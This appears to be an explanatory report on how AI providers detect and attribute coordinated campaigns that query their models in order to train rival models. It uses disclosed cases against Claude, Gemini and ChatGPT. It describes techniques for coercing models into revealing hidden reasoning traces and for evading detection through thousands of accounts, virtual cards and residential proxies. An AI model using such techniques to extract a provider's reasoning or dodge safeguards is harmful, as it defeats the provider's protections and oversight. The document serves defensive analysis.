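# How AI companies detect, attribute and disclose coordinated campaigns to copy their models

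## What coordinated querying campaigns are and who investigates them

A coordinated querying campaign is a set of prompts that an operator or group of operators sends to a company's AI model for a single purpose, usually through many accounts. The purpose is most often to train a rival model on the answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each employ investigators who look for such campaigns, link the accounts and judge who is behind them. The investigators took most of their methods from computer security, where analysts have tracked hacking groups for decades. But the people they investigate have accounts with the company, often pay for them, and send many requests that would look ordinary from anyone else.

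### Selling access to a model

The three companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. A customer opens an account, receives a secret key that identifies the account in every request, and pays according to the amount of text sent and received. The provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, but a developer who gathers enough of the model's answers can train a different model on them. This is all that distillation means, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

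### Distillation

In the technical vocabulary, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. A developer assembles prompts in some area of interest, say a few hundred thousand programming problems, sends them to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer. Supervised fine-tuning follows: the developer takes an existing student model and adjusts its weights so that, for each stored prompt, the teacher's answer becomes more probable. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, write the quantity that this training reduces as an average over everything the copier has collected:

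L(θ) = (1/KT) · Σₖ Σₜ ℓ(θ; qₜₖ, xₜₖ)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, q for a prompt, x for the teacher's answer, K for the number of accounts and T for the number of prompts sent through each. The loss ℓ is high when the student gives the teacher's answer a low probability. In their analysis, the gap between the student's error on the collected data and its error on fresh prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(KT). Collecting a hundred times as many answers cuts the gap to about a tenth, however the prompts are divided among accounts. The risk of getting caught depends much more on T, because an account that sends a whole training set in a few weeks has a conspicuously high query rate. A copier in a hurry therefore has good reason to raise K, which helps explain why campaigns use hundreds or thousands of accounts.

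The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can often score a sum or a piece of code, but an essay or a design needs a judge, which can be a stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes several variants in its *Issue Brief* (2026). In one, the copier asks the teacher for the score and its full grading method, including the criteria, how it finds errors and the weight it gives to each. In another, a third model called a discriminator learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the developer trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

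Distillation is not disreputable in itself. Developers distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, respond faster or fit on a phone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download. OpenAI offers its customers distillation tools, and Google Cloud sells a similar service. Companies also commonly distil other companies' models. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by a developer at the research institute Ai2, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese models with downloadable weights, and Ai2's Olmo models as distilled from a mix of open and closed models. The essay also recounts a court hearing at which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology,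 and Musk answered that AI companies generally do this.

Providers allow distillation only with their permission. Their terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, and Toner therefore classes the campaigns that the three companies disclosed in early 2026 as breaches of contract. Google goes further and calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. Other names for the practice include adversarial distillation, model extraction and distillation attack.

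Providers give a commercial reason and a safety reason for the ban. A competitor who distils a model catches up at a fraction of the original cost. The student model can also acquire the teacher's skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, without the training that makes the teacher refuse to help criminals. The safety argument suits the companies' commercial interest but does not depend on it, since ordinary fine-tuning on answers about code does little to train the student to refuse.

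Anthropic and Google define the offence differently, so their counts of attacks cannot be compared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) covers attempts of any size by researchers and companies around the world.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

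Current models work through a hard task in writing before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, may run to pages even when the answer is a single line. A student model that trains only on the answer to a competition mathematics problem, such as 42, learns what to output for that problem but very little about how to solve it. The trace shows how the problem was broken into smaller ones, including the false starts and the checks. Fine-tuning on it gives the student practice in each of those steps, and the method carries over to other problems.

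For this reason, providers usually withhold the trace and show the customer a summary. Copiers still try to get the trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one such campaign, of more than 100,000 prompts, in February 2026, and OpenAI reported another that September.

OpenAI tested how much a model's exact reasoning traces help in training a copy, and published the experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained two groups of student models from the same base model. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, one group received the exact traces of a strong teacher model and the other received the summaries and final answers that ordinary users see. The first group scored higher on most of the cybersecurity benchmarks. The advantage appeared after supervised fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement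 learning, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

That last round was light, which may matter a good deal. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a realistic copier keeps training after distillation. When they added reinforcement learning, simple attacks that used data easily obtainable from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. The two results are compatible because an exact trace probably gives a student a better start, and a laboratory with enough computing power can make up much of the difference later. The second result is more worrying for investigators because it means a campaign can be worthwhile even if it never tries to expose hidden reasoning.

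### Threat intelligence and what changes inside an AI company

Threat intelligence is the branch of computer security that studies who attackers are, what tools they use and whom they are likely to target next. Analysts rely on indicators, which are technical details that help them recognise the same operator again. When Anthropic exposed a network of fake dating apps in September 2026, for example, it published the network's web domains, the address of a server that relayed its traffic and the identifiers of two of its phone apps. Any other company can search its own records for these.

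Analysts then group activity that shares indicators or habits into a cluster, though they may not know who is responsible. Google labels such clusters UNC, for "uncategorized", followed by a number. For example, an actor it calls UNC6418 used Google's Gemini model to look for account credentials and email addresses. Soon afterwards, Google saw the same actor send deceptive emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google could track and stop this activity without identifying the actor.

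Once a cluster is well understood, it may receive a lasting name. One Iranian government-backed group was known for years as APT42 ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled and patient attackers who often work for a state). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renamed it CALANQUE ION, where the second word marks actors from Iran. Anthropic numbers its groups with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. Names from different companies rarely match one to one. Tarre (2026) points out in *Google rolls out new naming system for cyber threat actors* that each organisation draws the boundaries of a group according to what it can see.

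Attribution is the further judgement about which person or organisation is behind the activity, and it carries a stated level of confidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a cautiously worded example. OpenAI found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through services that disguise their location, and used phrases typical of people around China's public security system. It concluded that the accounts likely originated in China and likely supported work in line with the Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution employed the operators. It also found images in common with an older Chinese operation but judged that too little to prove a connection.

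Distillation campaigns don't fit this sequence well, because nobody breaks in. Google Threat Intelligence Group observes that stealing trade secrets used to require penetrating a company's network, whereas someone copying an AI model can use legitimate API access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stressed that the operators had broken no encryption and entered no database. Google notes that such attacks do not typically threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. The developer bears the loss, and the activity is an offence mostly because of how somebody later uses the answers, on computers that the provider cannot see.

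An AI provider can see more than an ordinary investigator because its logs may contain the operators' instructions to the model. A company that finds an intruder in its network, by contrast, has to infer the intruder's plans from the files and connections left behind. In the first of the two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June report, the operators asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which set out their objectives and their methods for escaping detection on Facebook.

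The content of a single prompt is poor evidence of copying. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method on its list also has benign uses. For example, a teacher may want step-by-step solutions to physics problems, and a software company may want a strong model to grade the output of a weak one. An investigator who mistakes such use for copying cuts off a paying customer. Even an investigator who correctly identifies copying may know only the name of a middleman, since many copiers buy access from proxy resellers. These services sell access to a model through accounts they control, which hides the real customer. US agencies and Anthropic also call them "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, they create accounts with false identities and with fake or stolen credit cards.

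Several security firms can analyse the same malware and compare their conclusions. An AI provider's logs are harder to share because they contain customers' private requests, and the provider that analyses them is both the injured party and, often, a commercial rival of the suspect.

### The teams

At Google, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) investigates distillation together with Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini. Google formed GTIG from its Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant Intelligence, part of a security firm it had bought. DeepMind uses findings about misuse to improve both Gemini and the classifiers, the programs that screen requests to it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the group draws on Gemini, its own research and Mandiant's work for organisations that have suffered a break-in. Mandiant's work lets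 Google see some attackers' activity outside its own AI service.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude models and works with a larger Safeguards department, which builds the defences. OpenAI has an intelligence and investigations team. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, presented the team's findings to reporters in a call that Scripps News covered. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

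All three companies also track fraud, influence operations that produce posts under false identities, and hackers who use models to write malicious code or choose targets. Anthropic's reporting for 2026 covers surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons as well.

### From prediction APIs to public accusations

Copying a model through its own interface is older than the chatbot. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, on the much simpler models that cloud companies then rented out. One example is logistic regression, which turns d measurements, about a loan applicant perhaps, into a probability p. The model computes

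log(p/(1−p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

so every query that returns p gives the attacker one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers w₁, …, w_d and b. With d + 1 suitable queries the attacker can solve for all of them and own the model. Against a language model with billions of weights, a copier settles for less: a student that behaves like the teacher on the tasks that matter.

The subject became widely known in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to build it. OpenAI received little sympathy. According to the essay *distilling the arguments down*, commentators pointed out that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without asking, and the AI companies soon stopped complaining in public. GTIG still saw frequent extraction attempts against Google's models during 2025. These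 came from private companies and researchers, and GTIG saw no direct attack on the models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

The companies disclosed more in February 2026. GTIG published its account on 12 February. Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts and named three Chinese firms. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Maldonado in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that on 30 September OpenAI described a campaign against its models and said that people working on behalf of the Chinese company Moonshot AI were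 behind the core of it.

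## How prompts reveal an attempt to copy a model

Investigators can ask what the sender of a set of prompts would do with the answers before they know who the sender is. A student model needs large amounts of particular kinds of text, so someone collecting it tends to write different requests from a customer with a problem to solve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists as hallmarks a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training), according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, a news report on a company briefing. All of these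 signs also occur in legitimate traffic, some of them very often.

### High volume on a few skills

A copier gains most by copying skills that its own model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual targets as mathematical and scientific reasoning, the interpretation of images and diagrams, general problem-solving, and agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax sent over 13 million exchanges aimed at agentic coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges had a somewhat wider range of targets, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

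Ordinary customers, however, pay for the same skills that copiers target. A company that sells a programming assistant may send millions of requests only about code, and it may also switch to a better model on the day of release. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) adds legal work, creative writing and customer service dialogue to the list of targets, which now covers much of what businesses buy from an AI provider.

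The subject of the prompts also does not reliably show which abilities the copier will gain. Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either field, because general reasoning carries over.

The form of the requests is probably more informative than their subject. A programmer sends pieces of one project, then error messages, then reports that the last fix broke something else. Tens of thousands of self-contained programming exercises with no follow-up questions look more like a training set, though they could also come from a company that runs coding courses.

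### Templates with small variations

Software that sends requests automatically often attaches the same instructions to each one and changes only the task. Anthropic published an approximation of prompts it had seen repeatedly, in which Claude is told to act as "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". Claude should deliver insights grounded in real data, not just summaries or visualisations, and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning".

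Every part of this prompt has an ordinary use. People often assign a model a role because they hope for a more competent answer. A manager who has to make a decision may well prefer conclusions to charts, and will want to see the reasoning to check it. The same instructions also give someone copying the model uniform, detailed answers that include the reasoning, which are good material for fine-tuning. An investigator who has only this one prompt can't tell an ordinary user from someone copying the model, and so has no reason to act.

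Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all target the same narrow capability. Suppose 300 accounts send 30,000 such prompts. Each account would send 100 on average, which one busy analyst could manage in a week or two. Together, the prompts would produce 30,000 worked analyses in a consistent style. Few people would need to read that many, but a developer could train a model on them.

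To find such a template, an investigator needs a way to measure how much two prompts have in common. One standard method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words and calculates

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of runs in the two prompts. J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Take two prompts of 50 words that share a 40-word template and end in different questions. The template contains 38 three-word runs, and each prompt has about 10 more of its own, so J is 38/58, or about 0.66. Two people who wrote their prompts independently would usually score close to zero. Rewording the template lowers the score without changing the request, so investigators also need methods that compare meaning. Anthropic says that it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems for distillation traffic, but its February account does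 not explain how they compare prompts.

A high score shows that two prompts have a common origin, which may be innocent. If a company sells a data-analysis tool and each customer connects it to their own Claude account, Anthropic will receive the same instructions from hundreds of unrelated accounts. A popular prompt on a website has a similar effect. The rest of the text may help distinguish these cases from copying. Customers of a real tool would attach their own sales figures or delivery records, with inconsistent column names, and ask about the results. A copier would be more likely to use public or invented data and move on after one answer. Anthropic's description also includes the word "coordinated", but the wording of the prompts can't establish coordination by itself.

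### Requests to write out hidden reasoning

Requests for reasoning range from ordinary to very suspicious. An ordinary request is to work step by step, which users have asked of models for years because it often improves the answer. Others, such as accountants, ask for reasoning because they have to know where a figure came from. Developers may also ask a model to put its reasoning and answer between different text markers so their software can separate them.

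Some prompts used to copy a model ask it to write out its reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the process that produced the answer, but another model can still be trained on it. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba had later automated a similar method, using software that added a fixed instruction to every request. The instruction made Claude write its reasoning between text markers before giving the final answer. Copiers can also obtain reasoning indirectly, through a method the Frontier Model Forum calls critiquing. They give the model a chain of reasoning to criticise and improve, then use the corrections to learn how the stronger model approaches the problem.

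A prompt that tries to get around the provider's protection of the reasoning trace is stronger evidence of copying than one that asks for an explanation. In one case Anthropic described, a laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A search for repeated wording might have missed the trial, because the requests shared an aim but deliberately used different methods.

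Security researchers also run trials like this, varying the technique and recording which attempts succeed. But once they have a success rate, they have little need to collect reasoning about thousands of unrelated problems. The larger campaign that followed is therefore better evidence of copying than the trial. Copiers will probably have to experiment more in future, because new defences appear to have cut the data they harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

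Prompts can also contain a model's full hidden reasoning. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, sent captured reasoning traces back to Claude to have them cleaned for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning process over ten days. Ordinary customers normally see only a summary of the reasoning, so it is unusually hard to find an innocent explanation for many full traces in someone's prompts.

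### Requests to grade answers and write exercises

A grading request typically contains a question, a candidate answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with marks for each. Anthropic found that DeepSeek sent such requests to use Claude as a reward model, which supplies the scores in reinforcement learning. This training commonly compares several answers to the same question, so the provider may receive one question eight or sixteen times, each time with a different answer, before receiving the next question.

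A schoolteacher who uses a model to mark thirty answers to one question against a fixed rubric produces much the same pattern as a copier who uses it to score another model's answers. The style of the answers would usually distinguish a class of teenagers from a language model. It would not distinguish a copier from a company testing its own chatbot, because both submit text written by a model. The provider can't see whether the scores go into the company's quality report or the copier's training run.

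The answers may even come from a competitor's model. Anthropic reported that Zhipu collected solutions to security exercises from another leading US laboratory's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, and that collecting Claude's own solutions was secondary. An investigator who looked only for people collecting Claude's answers to hard problems could have missed this.

Copiers also ask models to write the tasks used for training. Anthropic says that some campaigns aim to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi had Claude write both the developer's request and the model's reply in a conversation. The Frontier Model Forum also lists requests to label images, which produce training data for models that interpret pictures. Ordinary customers can make similar requests. Publishers need exercises, software testers need invented conversations, and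 an online shop may want labels for a hundred thousand product photographs.

The content of the prompts occasionally suggests a more specific purpose. DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This inference is reasonable, but any company running a chat service in China has to deal with the same topics and might want similar text for a simple filter.

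### Very broad coverage

Training a student model to reason well in general requires questions from many fields, so investigators also treat unusual breadth as a sign of copying. Anthropic lists reasoning "across diverse tasks" among DeepSeek's targets, though in the same disclosure it calls concentration in a few areas a hallmark of distillation.

If both narrow and broad traffic count as suspicious, any large customer could fall under suspicion. Investigators can use both signs only if they compare the traffic with what a plausible product would generate. A travel company's customers ask mostly about travel, and far more often about Paris than about Chad. A training set might contain equal numbers of questions about geometry, contract law and organic chemistry, because its designer wanted each subject represented. Such evenness would be more suspicious than breadth alone, since a general-purpose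 chatbot also receives questions about everything.

### Google's campaign of more than 100,000 prompts

Breadth was central to the one extraction campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in detail on 12 February 2026. Under the heading "Reasoning Trace Coercion", Google said that attackers had tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. They instructed Gemini that the language of its "thinking content" must be "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input", so a question in Korean, for example, would call for reasoning in Korean.

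Google identified more than 100,000 prompts and thought the breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to replicate Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, across a wide variety of tasks. It reported that its systems recognised the attack in real time and lowered its risk, protecting the internal reasoning traces. Google did not name a suspect.

The language instruction would be useful to a developer copying the model. A student model trained on Korean questions with English reasoning will tend to reason in English, so a developer who wants it to reason in Korean needs reasoning traces in Korean. But a company with Korean customers might give the same instruction if its app displays summaries of the model's thinking. The excerpt that Google published sets the language of the reasoning but contains no instruction to reveal it, though the rest of the prompt may have included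 one.

The breadth of the questions also has more than one possible explanation. A research group comparing Gemini's reasoning across languages could translate 2,000 test questions on a wide variety of tasks into 50 languages, which would produce 100,000 prompts. A chatbot company that forwards its users' questions to Gemini would also send broad, multilingual traffic. These cases should look different in the logs, because the research group would repeat each question in every language, while the chatbot's users would send greetings, typing errors and half-finished thoughts. Google presumably checked for these patterns, but it published no examples of the questions.

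Copying is still a good explanation because it accounts for both the interest in Gemini's reasoning and the range of subjects, but Google published too little evidence to rule out the alternatives. Even if Google was right that this was extraction, the operator may not have been a commercial rival, since Google attributes the extraction attempts it saw to researchers as well as private companies.

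Google's account also omits several facts that would help a reader to judge the case:

- **Dates.** If the prompts arrived in one day, they came at about 70 a minute. Over three months they would average about 1,100 a day, which a moderately successful app could exceed. OpenAI gave at least a starting point for the campaign it disclosed in September, when it placed the earliest observed activity in the first week of July.
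- **Number of accounts.** A single account that sends 100,000 prompts may belong to a large customer who made no effort to hide. A thousand accounts that send 100 each, all with the same unusual instruction, would suggest an attempt to avoid attention.
- **Method of detection.** Google does not say whether its systems reacted to the language instruction, to the range of questions or to something about the accounts.
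- **Amount obtained.** Google says that it lowered the risk and protected the traces, but it does not say whether any traces escaped or how many ordinary answers the operators received.

The last omission matters most for judging the outcome. Real-time recognition is hard to reconcile with a total of 100,000 prompts, unless Google let the campaign continue while withholding the reasoning, or recognised the attack at some point and then found earlier prompts in its logs. In either case, the operators may have kept many final answers and summaries, which have some value for training, particularly to a developer who continues with reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues found. Google also says it has defences that can make answers less useful to a student model, but does not say whether it used them here.

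Press coverage filled few of these gaps. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) reported that Google had blocked the accounts involved and strengthened its safeguards. TechInformed, a trade publication, repeated the number of prompts but didn't add a date, the number of accounts or the detection method.

### From the prompt to the campaign

Some defences work on one prompt at a time. A provider can refuse to display hidden reasoning to anyone, and a customer who asked out of curiosity loses very little. Banning an account for copying requires a judgement about the customer's purpose, which a single prompt rarely supports. OpenAI therefore treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate tasks, and reports progress on each separately. Providers also have a commercial reason to wait for more evidence. Toner told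 the Senate that they have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. A rule that blocked every request for worked reasoning or a grade would drive away many customers.

Investigators have to judge copying from the whole campaign, because even all the traffic from one account may be too little to reveal it. Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi more than 400,000 requests made over 20 days from more than 1,500 accounts. That is about 13 requests per account per day, which a programmer with an AI assistant can easily exceed in a morning. Only the combined traffic shows how many requests share a template, how evenly they cover a list of subjects, or whether a small trial came before a large collection.

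But an investigator who combines accounts must avoid circular reasoning. If the investigator searches the logs for everyone who used a certain template, the resulting group will look repetitive because it was selected that way, so the repetition is no further evidence of coordination. A shared template would be much better evidence if the investigator had first grouped the accounts for an unrelated reason, such as a shared payment method, and then found that they were sending the same template.

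Sometimes the content of prompts gives no sign of copying. Anthropic found that over ten days, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from people with real problems to solve, including an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, who believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. However, the requests passed through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it sent none of those prompts itself. Proxy resellers can also partly hide copying by mixing it with requests from unrelated customers.

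## How separate accounts are linked into one campaign

Copiers divide their requests among hundreds or thousands of accounts, so investigators must work out which accounts belong together before they can add up the traffic. They look for details the accounts share, such as a payment card, a network address or a habit of sending requests at the same moment. Most of these details can also have innocent causes, so investigators can mistakenly link an unrelated user's account to the campaign.

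### Why a single account looks ordinary

The totals that companies publish work out to surprisingly few exchanges (prompts with their answers) per account. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed campaigns that made 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account in total. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 per account per day. According to Johnson, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July in the campaign it disclosed in September, an average of four per user.

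These averages hide differences between accounts. Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them and the operators open new ones, so few accounts probably lasted all 45 days of the Alibaba campaign. If a typical account lasted nine days, it had about 128 exchanges a day. That is still modest for a coding agent, which sends a new request after almost every step.

Even in the busiest traffic, the average account falls within the range of ordinary customers. Anthropic reported in September that the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account. A rule that flagged every account with more than 1,000 requests a day would have missed the average account in that campaign and caught many software companies.

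Spreading the work across many accounts also lets a copier collect more answers in a day, because providers limit how fast each account can send requests. It makes bans less disruptive too. If 25,000 accounts share the work equally, banning one removes 0.004% of the capacity. Anthropic thought that DeepSeek's accounts were "load balancing", which means that software sends each request to an account with spare capacity. Web companies use the same technique to keep their sites running when a server fails.

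### Where the accounts come from

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Chinese developers who want to use it turn to proxy resellers. A typical reseller opens accounts in bulk and runs a relay, a server that accepts a customer's request, forwards it through one of the accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic calls the networks behind these services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

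The operators of these accounts try to give them little in common. Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that relied on disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies. A virtual card is a temporary card number that a payment company issues on request, so each account can have its own. Residential proxies route requests through household internet connections, so the requests appear to come from many different homes.

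Stolen API keys give a copier accounts with genuine names and payment records, often with a long history of normal use. The rightful owner may still be using the key. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Pro account and company organization both banned for "Distillation"*, a travel company wrote that OpenAI had deactivated its API account and a paid personal account together. The company said it trained no models, and blamed a stolen key for a short spike in charges on 5 June, far above its usual level. This is only the customer's version, but it is plausible, since the logs would have shown the spike and the company's own work under the same name.

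Subscriptions are another source. They cost a fixed amount per month, so each answer costs less the more an account is used. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for subscriptions with unusually high use for their price and new accounts that go straight to maximum use. A freelancer who has just bought a coding assistant and uses it heavily could show both signs.

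Sharing is also common among people with no interest in training a model. In *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) collected complaints about a wave of OpenAI bans in November. The people affected had shared team seats, resold free credits or used tools that turn a subscription to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, into an API for others. Student account holders also complained, as did some users who said they had done none of this. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so we can't tell from these complaints how many bans concerned distillation.

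When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, the cloud company handles sign-up and payment, so the model's developer sees less information about the customer. Aggregators, which offer models from many companies through one interface, can remove further details. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* quotes a memo in which OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". Moonshot combined several access routes and account types, which Anthropic said made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

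On its own API, a provider still sees each request's text, API key, time and chosen model, and the IP address of the last computer that relayed the request. It also has whatever the customer entered at sign-up.

### What accounts can have in common

A payment card that appears on 40 accounts usually means that one person or organisation pays for all of them, but different people may use them. For example, a web agency may pay for its clients' accounts, and a university may pay for its laboratories' accounts. Virtual cards make the link harder to find. The first digits of the card numbers may still reveal a common issuer, but an issuer has thousands of unrelated customers. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts can use one card or one device. This raises the cost of a campaign, but it also leads operators to use more cards, so investigators find fewer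 matches.

Network addresses are easy to compare, but a match doesn't always mean that accounts are linked. If 200 accounts send requests from one rented server, the same software probably controls them. If they send requests from one office, campus or mobile network, they may be unrelated, because such networks often place many users behind a single public address. A single account used from many addresses can also be suspicious. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that copiers used accounts this way, which suggests that several people or machines share a key. But a company whose product runs on servers in ten countries might produce the same pattern.

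Sign-up details can reveal automatically created accounts, such as through 300 registrations within an hour, email addresses that follow a formula, or the same telephone number on many accounts. A programming course in which every student registers at the start of the lesson produces a similar burst, as does a start-up competition that hands out free credits. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says are the routes fraudsters exploit most often. Honest customers who use these routes also arrive in groups and have similar details.

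Request metadata is the technical information sent with a prompt, such as the name and version of the software that sent it, the settings for the answer and any labels the customer's program attaches. Anthropic used metadata in all three of its February cases but did not disclose which fields it used. Two accounts that share an unusual combination of settings may run the same private program or just the same public one, since anyone who installs a popular coding tool without changing its settings will send nearly identical metadata. A shared internal project name in a label would be much better evidence than a shared version number.

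Timing can link accounts that have different cards and addresses. Anthropic observed synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts. Unrelated accounts can also be active at the same times, because customers in one time zone start work at about the same hour and scheduled programs often start exactly on the hour. A handover between accounts is stronger evidence. For example, one account might reach its limit after the 5,000th question in a numbered list, and another might send question 5,001 two seconds later. If this happens 50 times between the same two accounts, coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation, although a legitimate company with two accounts might also use them in turn.

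A ban can produce a similar handover on a larger scale. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A provider that sees the same work stop in one group of accounts and resume in another has reason to link them. The move could be innocent if the ban closed down a reseller and its customers went elsewhere, but their work should then scatter over several services instead of arriving in one place.

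A shared template can also link accounts, but customers of one software product may all send the same instructions without knowing each other.

Copiers also tend to move to a new model as soon as it appears, as MiniMax did. This alone is weak evidence that accounts are linked, because many programmers read about a release on the same day and some software selects the newest model automatically, so thousands of unrelated accounts move together. The evidence is stronger if the accounts also send the new model the same questions they sent the old one, in the same order. A company that tests each new model before adopting it would do this too, but it would rarely need hundreds of accounts.

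Investigators need more than one shared detail to link accounts because a large provider has so many accounts to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2). If two unrelated accounts have a one in a million chance of sharing some detail, a search for that detail would still return about 500,000 unrelated pairs. If a second detail is just as rare and independent of the first, on average fewer than one unrelated pair would share both by chance.

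### An example with ten accounts

This invented case shows how a cluster grows. A provider has a million customers, and an investigator has records of ten of them. Account A attracted attention because it sends thousands of grading requests with the same detailed rubric.

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Repeated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Own | Grading |
| B | Card 1 | Own | Grading |
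| C | Card 1 | Own | Grading |
| D | Card 1 | Relay | Grading |
| E | Own | Relay | Grading |
| F | Own | Relay | Grading |
| G | Card 2 | Relay | Translation |
| H | Card 2 | Relay | Translation |
| I | Card 2 | Own | Translation |
| J | Own | Own | None |

The investigator begins with A and adds every account that shares any detail with an account already in the group. The investigator adds B, C and D because they share Card 1 with A, then E, F, G and H because they share the relay with D, and finally account I because it shares Card 2 with G and H. Nine of the ten accounts now appear to form one campaign, although A and I have no card, address or instructions in common.

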